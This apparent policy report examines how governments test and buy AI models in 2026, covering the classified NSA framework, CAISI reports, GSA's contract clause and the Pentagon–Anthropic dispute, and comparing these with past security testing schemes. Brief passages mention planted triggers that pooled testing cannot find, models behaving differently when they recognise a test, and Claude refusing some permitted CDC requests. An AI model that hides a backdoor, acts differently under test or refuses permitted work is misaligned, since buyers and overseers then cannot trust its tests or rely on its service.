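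Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a more secretive arrangement. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' skill at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. These partners are meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

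The order rules out using this process as a licence. Developers can decline to take part and don't need the NSA's approval to sell a model, so a buyer can't treat a model's release as a sign that it passed a government test.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified but that the order doesn't classify the framework itself. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the list of trusted partners is undisclosed. When the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government released 132 pages in September with nearly everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The NSA's deputy director had not named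 the participating companies either, according to DiMolfetta.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why the rules for choosing trusted partners should be secret too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners and that federally funded research centres check the evaluations. These centres already do classified work and take no money from the developers they would assess. The proposals would allow some scrutiny without releasing the questions.

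Public results from CAISI have also become scarcer. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre resume, arguing that the centre's DeepSeek findings had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

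The pause can't have been complete, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both dated July. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or made exceptions. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November, although the draft guide on uplift appeared later that month. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and influence.

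### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they see more than any customer does. Depending on what each company shows them, these evaluators could examine training records, unreleased models, or other information that can't be learned by questioning a chatbot.

Both companies had also signed a voluntary pact with the White House in September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pact focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The embedded evaluators still work by invitation, on terms the companies set. These evaluators are better placed than a purchasing team to judge how a developer trains and guards its models, but they don't check whether a particular government's chatbot gives the right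 income limit.

### What a foreign buyer learns

A ministry in a small country that wants a chatbot but has no agreement with any developer learns nothing from the classified American tests. It can't find out whether the model it is considering is covered, how it scored or who used it first. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that even American allies outside the process were left uncertain. The ministry might first learn of a serious concern when it loses access to the product. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the American government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills.

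This ministry can read anything the embedded evaluators publish, which could help it choose between developers. CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models give it figures on hijacking and refusals, and it can repeat some of the tests. But the latest report dates from July, and developers replace their models every few months. The ministry would also have to run its own tests in its own languages, because CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers differed between Chinese and English.

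### Would it help to pool the results?

Many buyers together could find faults that each would miss alone. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations and 50 agencies each check 1,000 live conversations, they would expect to see it about five times in total, while any one agency would most likely miss it.

Pooling can also show where a fault comes from. Suppose twelve agencies use benefits chatbots from different integrators, eight running on model M and four on model N. Six wrongly tell carers that they can't claim, and all six run on M. If the choice of model made no difference, all six failures would fall among the eight M chatbots only about 3% of the time (28 of the 924 ways to choose six from twelve). No single agency could have seen this pattern by testing only its own chatbot. The agencies would still have to rule out other causes, such as a filter that the M chatbots share or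 an outdated leaflet that several integrators copied.

Agencies that test in different ways will find more faults than a larger number that all test the same way. A hundred agencies that test only in English will miss a fault that appears only in Chinese. If they all use the same language model to mark the answers, they will also repeat its marking mistakes.

Pooled complaints from real use might catch some behaviour that a model shows only outside tests. If a chatbot failed 2% of the time in trials but 6% of the time in live samples across 30 agencies, specialists would have a reason to investigate, though the cause may be mundane, such as claimants asking harder questions than the testers did.

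No realistic pool is likely to find a planted trigger. If a trigger were eight random letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities. A thousand agencies that each sent a million random strings would together have roughly a 0.5% chance of finding it, and claimants don't type random strings. Pooling also doesn't reveal training records or unreleased models, because a thousand customers have the same black-box access as one.

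A pool of test results can expose some faults with fairly modest records: the model and its version, the host, the language, the question type and what went wrong. The repository of purchasing lessons that GAO recommended could hold these records. Agencies should describe the failures without sharing their held-out questions, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely. They may also need the vendor's permission to share results outside government, for example with a foreign ministry that runs its chatbot on the same model, because M-25-22 protects only internal sharing.

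## Have purchase-linked tests changed technology markets before?

Governments tied purchases to tests long before they bought chatbots. The US government has done so for operating systems, security software and encryption. It also publishes rankings of face recognition software, and some California cities have required their own new buildings to meet a private environmental standard. Vendors mostly abandoned the most ambitious part of the oldest scheme, but the green building rules changed what private developers built.

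### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for secure operating systems, known as the Orange Book. It graded systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. The requirements for class C2 included logins, audit records and controls that let users decide who could open their files. From class B1 upwards, a system also needed "mandatory" security, meaning it had to label files by classification and stop programs from copying secret data where people with lower clearances could read it. The department expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up, because it thought commercial customers would want mandatory security too.

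Teams from the government and its research centres did the testing, under a new centre at the National Security Agency. Lipner (2015), who reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran a security programme at Microsoft, describes the evaluations in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He gives no total cost, but says much of the effort went into documentation. Evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower evaluation classes, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers didn't use.

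Vendors also found the results hard to predict. A 1982 draft named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 it got only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this check would slow the product too much, though a competing product included it and got C2. In 1988 a contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

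Lipner's table lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only 15 were at B2 or above. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation of a major vendor's product because too few customers wanted the product. IBM gave its B2 operating system to a consultancy.

The lower classes did better once agencies had to buy them. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so private buyers got the C2 features too. Those features are common today, though Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway.

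Private buyers did not want mandatory security, and even the military found it awkward. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, an email system built on the underlying model was almost unusable. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good, and that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built their products.

### The Common Criteria

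An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. From July 2002, US policy required agencies to choose evaluated products when they bought commercial security technology for national security systems. Commercial laboratories now did most of the testing, and the National Security Agency reviewed their work. The vendor chose the laboratory, negotiated its price and wrote the "security target", a description of what the product was supposed to do. A certificate showed that the product matched this description, not that it was secure.

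Vendors new to the scheme often underestimated how long it took. Laboratory officials said vendors needed about six months on average just to prepare the documents, according to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006). In Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco official said products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten said the versions on the approved list were not the latest. The policy allowed agencies to defer compliance case by case when evaluated products lacked the most current technology, so slow testing could give agencies grounds for an exception.

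Vendors still took part, and the American list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said the evaluations had improved how they developed software. Officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation found software flaws and that the average evaluation led to two or three fixes. That figure is an estimate, since the programme had never collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because of nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. A vendor could also remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

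Critics thought the scheme rewarded paperwork. GCN (2007), a trade magazine on government technology, quoted the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro as saying that vendors who disliked one evaluator's demands were taking their products to another. This problem is predictable when the seller pays the tester and outsiders can't repeat the test.

Private buyers could consult the list, and vendors saved money because 22 countries accepted the same lower-level certificates. But Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specified features.

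### Validated encryption

According to NIST, federal agencies may use only cryptography that has been tested and validated. The standard, FIPS 140, applies to the cryptographic module, the part of a product that encrypts data and manages the keys. Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. The two partners have validated more than 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

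In 2002 the programme's director said that testing had found flaws in 80 of 164 modules, in areas such as random number generation and key management, and security flaws in 88 of 332 encryption algorithms (27%), according to LinuxSecurity's *FIPS Testing Finds Lots Of Mistakes In Crypto IT*. Later NIST figures, based on quarterly reports from the laboratories, show that vendors corrected security flaws in 61% of modules and 8% of algorithms during testing. The algorithm figure may have fallen because vendors learned from earlier failures or reused code that had already passed. NIST was promoting its own programme with these numbers, and they don't show how serious the flaws were. They are still better evidence than the Common Criteria ever produced that testing led vendors to fix products before agencies bought them.

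Validation is expensive for a small company. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an industry analysis, estimates that it can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. Hurst (2026) gives a recent example of the delay in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, and the validated version followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. Of the 854 validation records Hurst counted under the current standard, only 23 covered either of the two main new algorithms.

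Even a security fix can make a vendor wait for validation again. According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*, a patched version of a validated module is not itself validated, though the old version remains so. An agency may therefore have to choose between a validated module with a known vulnerability and a patched one without validation.

The backlog has forced officials to allow exceptions. In July 2026, 285 modules were under review and another 234 were in laboratory testing. Certificates under the previous standard were due to expire for new purchases that September. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told providers they could keep using an expired module or switch to one still awaiting approval, as long as they recorded the choice as an open vulnerability.

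Vendors have adapted by sharing tested parts. A company that uses OpenSSL's module unchanged can now put its own name on the module's validation instead of going through a full evaluation. Private buyers may benefit too, because some validated modules are also parts of ordinary software. One supplies encryption to the standard library of Go, a popular programming language. But Hurst notes that private users already have the new quantum-resistant methods in their browsers, while agencies and regulated companies have had to wait for validated versions.

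### Face recognition rankings

Unlike the other federal schemes, NIST's face recognition evaluations have no general rule requiring vendors to enter, although OMB memorandum M-24-18, since replaced, referred to them. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs it holds. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported that the main set in one 2018 test had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people.

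A face recognition algorithm can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or it can wrongly match photographs of two different people. NIST fixes the rate of one error and compares algorithms on the other. In March 2026, an algorithm from Iris ID missed about 1.1% of true matches when set to allow one false match per million comparisons. That put it 112th among more than 350 algorithms in one category, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication.

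NIST does the testing itself, so developers don't have to hire a laboratory. They can submit a new version every four months, according to NIST. The agency can also respond quickly to events. When masks became common in 2020, it tested 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March and published the results on 30 November, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*.

Vendors care about the rankings. In August 2026 the French company Idemia advertised its first places, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). In 2020 another vendor, Rank One, told buyers to avoid competitors that had not entered the tests for three years or more, according to Biometric Update. Some vendors have improved a great deal between submissions. The latest version of an algorithm now owned by Entrust ranked 178th in one category, up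 from 289th, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026).

None of this proves that the rankings caused the improvement. Machine learning was advancing quickly anyway, and there is no similar industry without a public ranking to compare it with. Still, the rankings give private buyers information they could hardly produce themselves. A bank can look up an algorithm's error rate for free. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes how the agency also measured differences in results between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms in 2019. A shop with a badly lit ceiling camera would still need its own test, because the largest image set in the 2018 evaluation consisted of reasonably well-controlled portraits.

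### Green buildings

The clearest evidence that public purchasing can change a private market comes from construction. Some Californian cities adopted policies requiring new government buildings to be green. Many used LEED, a standard under which the US Green Building Council, a private body, certifies buildings that earn enough points for features such as energy efficiency. Private developers did not have to follow these policies.

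Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government green procurement spillovers*, tested whether cities' green purchasing policies for their own buildings led private developers to build green too. Environmentally minded cities might have more green buildings even without a policy, so the researchers matched cities that had policies with similar cities that didn't, and followed them over time. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on a factor that made a city more likely to adopt a policy but had no other connection with private demand for green buildings.

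NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a summary of the research, reports that the LEED standard spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in cities with green building procurement policies as in cities of similar size, demographics and environmental preferences without them. It also spread to neighbouring cities. Simcoe and Toffel found that local suppliers had invested in green building expertise, which may explain the spread, since an architect who learns the standard for a new library can also use it on an office block in the next town.

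This is much stronger evidence than a vendor's press release, but it only measures how many developers adopted the standard. It doesn't show that the buildings saved enough energy to justify the cost of designing and certifying them, or that private owners were better off.

### Do AI models meet the same conditions?

A test gives vendors a reason to improve if it measures something that stays the same long enough for them to work on it. Face recognition error rates and LEED points meet this condition. The Orange Book met it less well because evaluators kept reinterpreting the requirements. Tests of AI models meet it for some purposes. A benefits agency can measure how often a chatbot gives the right income limit, and the measure will mean much the same next year even if the limit changes. Resistance to jailbreaks is less stable, since a model that withstood last year's attacks may fail against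 this year's. There is no agreed measure of whether a general-purpose model is safe.

Tests also have to finish before the products they cover are replaced. OpenSSL's validation took 19 months, and a developer that replaced its model every four months would release four successors in that time. The test itself needn't be slow. The comparison of two benefits chatbots would take one person about five weeks, and software can repeat many tests overnight. Most of the risk of delay comes from adding documents, outside reviewers and a queue. An AI scheme could avoid some of that delay by publishing results for each version instead of issuing certificates meant to last for years.

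The case for granting few waivers has two weaknesses. Vendors enter NIST's face recognition evaluations even though there is no requirement to waive. Under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, agencies needed exceptions largely because approved products were late or out of date, so the waivers may have been more a result of slow testing than a separate cause of failure. Still, a vendor has less reason to pay for a test if agencies will buy its product without one. American agencies can already buy AI untested, since M-25-22 makes the pre-award test easy to skip.

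Private buyers also need to see the result, and it has to be informative. They can read NIST's face recognition rankings or ask whether a building has a LEED certificate. The Common Criteria published a list too, but buyers could learn little from a listing about how well the product would resist an attack. GSA has not published its scores for Grok. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is closer to the face recognition rankings because it will publish its scores, but it is still small.

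### Why the comparison may mislead

The best reason to distrust these comparisons is that most of the earlier schemes checked products against a specification, and a general-purpose AI model doesn't have one. An encryption algorithm should give one correct output for each input, so a laboratory can compare its outputs with known answers. An architect can read the LEED rules and design a building to meet them. Nobody can write down the right reply to everything a user might type. A developer whose model fails a safety test may not know how to fix it without making something else worse, even if it badly wants the contract. If so, the success of the green building policies is a poor guide to AI, and the failure of the Common Criteria, which tested products against vendors' written claims, may be too.

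Face recognition is a partial counterexample to this argument. It also uses machine learning, nobody can specify in advance how an algorithm should recognise a face, and NIST tests the algorithms by sampling their behaviour. But a face recognition algorithm performs one task, and any two photographs either show the same person or don't. Testing a model on questions about benefit rules is fairly similar. Testing its knowledge of chemical weapons, or its tendency to behave differently when it recognises a test, is much less like anything in the earlier schemes.

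The comparison could also make buyers too pessimistic. IBM built its B2 operating system for customers who wanted unusually high security, and there were too few of them. A company that serves the same hosted model to everyone could give a repair made for one government to all its customers at little extra cost. But if it made the repair in a filter that only the government's account uses, private buyers would gain nothing.

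## Does buying power change what vendors do?

Governments can use a purchase to make a vendor accept tests, give notice of changes and repair a product. They have much less power over the developers of the leading models, for whom even a large public contract is a small sale. The US government tried two approaches in 2026. GSA wrote new testing rights into its AI contracts, while the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two restrictions on the use of its model, Claude.

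### When can a buyer afford to refuse?

Suppose a benefits agency's test shows that a chatbot gives carers wrong advice, and the agency tells the vendor to fix the fault or lose the contract. The threat will probably work if the agency can manage without the product, a rival sells an acceptable alternative, the contract is worth more to the vendor than the fix would cost, and the vendor can fix the fault.

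Any of these conditions can fail. An agency whose old contract runs out next month can't easily wait for a fix. A rival chatbot that runs on the same model may give carers the same wrong advice. A $300,000 contract pays for replacing an outdated leaflet but not for retraining a model, and a vendor that only resells the model can't retrain it at all.

An agency can also weaken its own position by asking for too much. If three vendors are bidding and a burdensome condition drives two away, the third can ignore most of what the agency wants. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents firms that sell to the federal government, made this argument about the first draft of GSA's AI terms and predicted fewer willing vendors and higher prices. Sellers have an obvious interest in making this argument, but a vendor with plenty of private customers can decline to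 bid.

### How small the sale is

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the Pentagon had spent all of it at a steady rate, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter, about 1.8% of its $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of November 2026. At that level, $25 million was 0.15% of quarterly revenue, and the full $200 million was little more than one day's revenue.

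Even if Anthropic had also received the Pentagon's similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four awards together would have equalled about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. These figures understate the government's importance as a customer because they leave out other agencies and the defence contractors that build Claude into their own products. But when a developer grows twelvefold in a year, almost any buyer's share of its revenue shrinks, and the buyer loses leverage through no fault of its own.

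An agency has more influence over an integrator. A contract the size of DWP's, £19.5 million, could be the largest a small software firm wins all year.

An agency that buys an AI system through one of GSA's deals at a dollar or less gains almost nothing by threatening to withhold payment. Grok, for example, costs 42 cents. Penalties tied to the price are also small. Will reports that under GSA's new contract terms, a contractor whose contract is terminated for cause owes at most 25% of the affected order towards the cost of removing the system. That is about 10 cents on a 42-cent order, though it would be more if the agency had also ordered paid services.

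Vendors that sell at these prices presumably expect other benefits. Staff get used to a product and build their work around it, so when the discount ends, the agency must either pay full price or move that work to another product. Government approval also helps vendors sell to other customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later a cloud security authorisation at the highest level for unclassified work. Both make Claude easier to sell to defence contractors. A federal customer is also good publicity, especially for a company about to sell shares.

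When a product is nearly free, an agency's leverage comes mostly from its power to withdraw the product from its staff. This power is greatest in the first weeks, before anybody depends on the product, and probably weakest when the discount expires. An agency that accepts a 42-cent chatbot should therefore test it and settle the contract terms at the start, even though the low price makes both steps seem unnecessary.

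### GSA's contract clause, in three versions

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 sets conditions for AI that vendors sell to agencies through GSA contracts. GSA issued the first draft on 6 March 2026, revised it on 17 June and put a final version into effect on 19 October. Because GSA negotiates for many agencies, the clause is the best available example of a large buyer setting terms for the whole market.

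The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the most ambitious. It would have limited contractors to American AI and made them responsible for the conduct of every company that supplied it. Agencies would have received a licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose, and the AI could not have refused a task because of a vendor's own policies, although GSA did not ask vendors to retrain their models. These terms closely resemble what the Pentagon had just demanded of Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, notes that GSA released the draft soon after the government's public break with Anthropic.

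| Subject | March draft | June draft | In effect from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the government | Its own automated tests of the finished system, at any time; contractor must supply the tools | Kept, with no warning needed | Kept; contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Replacement of a model | Reasonable efforts to give access to the new version before the old one goes: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Same periods | Same periods, with weaker duties if another company retires the model |
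| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening according to risk | Requirements on foreign control need not reach fully open models or open-source components |
| Neutrality | Efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles", with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Ban on partisan or ideological judgements kept | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; government may still test for ideological content |
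| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, without limit, if it broke the neutrality terms | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA kept nearly all the requirements that let it examine a product, such as an interface for automated tests, which a vendor can provide at fairly low cost. It made concessions mainly on demands that vendors could meet only by changing another company's model, or could not meet at all, such as a guarantee that a language model will never give a slanted answer.

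GSA's clause fills part of a gap in OMB's rules by supplying contract wording for the testing right. M-25-22 tells agencies to secure access for tests but leaves each one to write the terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that GSA also lets the government test the system as deployed and configured for its users, not just the bare model. The March draft classed GSA's test questions as government data, which vendors may not use for training, so the clause would have helped keep a held-out test set out of training data.

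All these rights begin once a contract exists, so the clause does not give an agency a trial before it buys. But agencies place many separate orders through GSA's contracts, and an agency that gets a bad result could warn others that haven't yet ordered.

GSA's wording on harmful changes could be easy to exploit. If the contractor identifies a change that makes the model materially more biased, less accurate or less well guarded, it must report the change within seven days. A contractor that never looks for such changes has nothing to report, so the agency's own tests are more useful than the notice.

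### Who objected, and what GSA changed

Companies sent more than 75 comments on the June draft. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the duties in that draft passed down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no government contract.

Two companies objected to this arrangement. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells a platform for running other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Nvidia objected on behalf of companies that publish open models. Such a publisher may never see government data or know that an agency is using its model, so it could not carry out duties to protect the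 data.

Both complaints are partly valid, but accepting both would leave nobody responsible for the model. If the model gives carers wrong advice, the integrator can blame the developer, and the developer can say it never dealt with the agency.

GSA settled the matter by requiring subcontractors to follow the clause only if they handle government data. The main contractor must now make "best efforts" to vet them. This works for protecting data, which is the clause's main purpose, but less well for addressing faults in the model itself. If an integrator downloads a developer's weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer handles no government data and so has no obligations to the agency.

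Smaller vendors worried about cost. ACT (2026), a trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies, asked for technical help for small businesses and an exemption for open-weight developers that host no services. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and risk-based screening of foreign ownership, but wanted GSA to phase in the clause. GSA later exempted fully open models, whose training data, code and weights are all published, from the requirements on foreign control, but did not exempt models for which only the weights are published.

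The contractors' coalition also said its members could not force a developer to disclose every intermediate step an AI system takes. In the final clause, GSA asks for a summary of these steps only where the system performs and records them. It warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning" (quoted in Zava). An agency can use the summary to check which documents a chatbot consulted, but not to find out why it misread one.

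In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, a GSA spokesperson said the agency had revised the clause to cut duplicate paperwork, clarify contractors' duties and make the terms more commercially workable. Reactions were mostly favourable. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, said in the same article that the neutrality changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the public market.

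Companies did not win on every point. GSA can now suspend a model without linking the suspension to a performance problem. It also extended the clause to document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause could therefore cover an assistant in an office package that an agency treats as exempt from M-25-22.

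### What has changed since November

GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of preapproved vendors on 6 November. By early December, no agency appeared to have announced that it had tested or suspended a model under the clause, so there is no evidence yet that vendors have changed a product because of it. Contracting officers may add the clause to older contracts but don't have to, so its effects will probably be slow to appear.

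Some of the terms may do little to change vendors' behavior. On 30 September Anthropic told its customers, including private ones, that it would retire one of its older models on 30 November, and recommended a successor. That 61 days' notice is about twice the 30-day evaluation period that GSA asks for, so the term added little in this case.

The clause may do more for agencies that buy through integrators. But GSA had to accept a weaker term there, because an integrator can't promise an agency more notice than the developer gives it. When the developer retires a model, the integrator only has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

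In a blog post, Zava advises private companies to borrow the structure of GSA's clause when they renew contracts, and to ask during a pilot for proof that each right works, such as a completed test run on the live system. If enough buyers did this, vendors might build the testing interface into their standard products. That would be a modest version of what happened with green buildings in California, but one blog post doesn't show that it has begun.

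### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". According to the California court's order, the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

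On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

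Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

The government's case rested on Anthropic's continued control over Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that he came to doubt the software would keep working after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon by arguing that a vendor of critical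 AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander would indeed find it hard to plan around a tool whose maker might object during an operation.

Anthropic replied that it had no such control because it couldn't switch Claude off or see how the Pentagon was using it, and that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had based the restrictions on how its models behaved in training and testing. It considered Claude too unreliable to run lethal weapons without a human, and believed existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

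On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy from any company it liked, but found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down the designation under one law and blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

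Hegseth had made a second designation under a broader law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function, and the majority held that the motive doesn't matter. The judges reasoned that Anthropic could manipulate Claude without a remote switch, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

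Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a company that openly enforces limits its customer dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic could also have to choose between accepting the secretary's terms and being called a security threat.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department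 of War*). On 20 November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

### Pressure without a failed test

Agencies can use buying power to try to make vendors remove safeguards as well as add them. The Pentagon used it to remove two limits that Anthropic had justified on grounds of safety and civil liberties. It was not acting on a bad test result. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and Lin found that, outside the talks over restrictions, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on its performance.

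The Pentagon would dispute that description, since a model that refuses a lawful order in combat could also lead to deaths. Testers could have gathered some evidence on this by giving the Pentagon's version of Claude 1,000 lawful military tasks and counting the refusals. The appeals court's point about future versions is harder to answer with a test, but a buyer can keep the old version running until the new one has passed, which is the purpose of GSA's 30-day period. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could make a clean break rather than face the delay and uncertainty of examining each use.

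The campaign had mixed results as leverage. The Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's rivals, and Hegseth told Anthropic so. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before the first threat of a designation in the court's account. It kept the last two even when it stood to lose far more than the $200 million award. The company regarded those two as part of its purpose, and it had enough other customers to survive the loss.

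The government put the most pressure on Anthropic by trying to control other companies' purchases. Anthropic told the courts that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, many times what the Pentagon had agreed to pay it. A government that orders its contractors to stop buying, rather than only withdrawing its own business, acts more like a regulator, and Lin held that this order went beyond what the law allowed.

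Other vendors will have noticed what happened to Anthropic after it told its customer what its product could not safely do. If they conclude that keeping quiet about such limits is wiser, agencies will get less honest documentation from them. There is no direct evidence of this so far, and some vendors may conclude the opposite, because Anthropic stayed in business and won one of its two cases.

An earlier incident shows that a buyer can influence a vendor without threats. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its public health work.

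### Buyers with little market weight

The Pentagon's $200 million did not persuade Anthropic to relax its last two restrictions, so a small country's chatbot contract will not persuade a developer to make any expensive change. A ministry that spends $2 million a year on Claude would contribute about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

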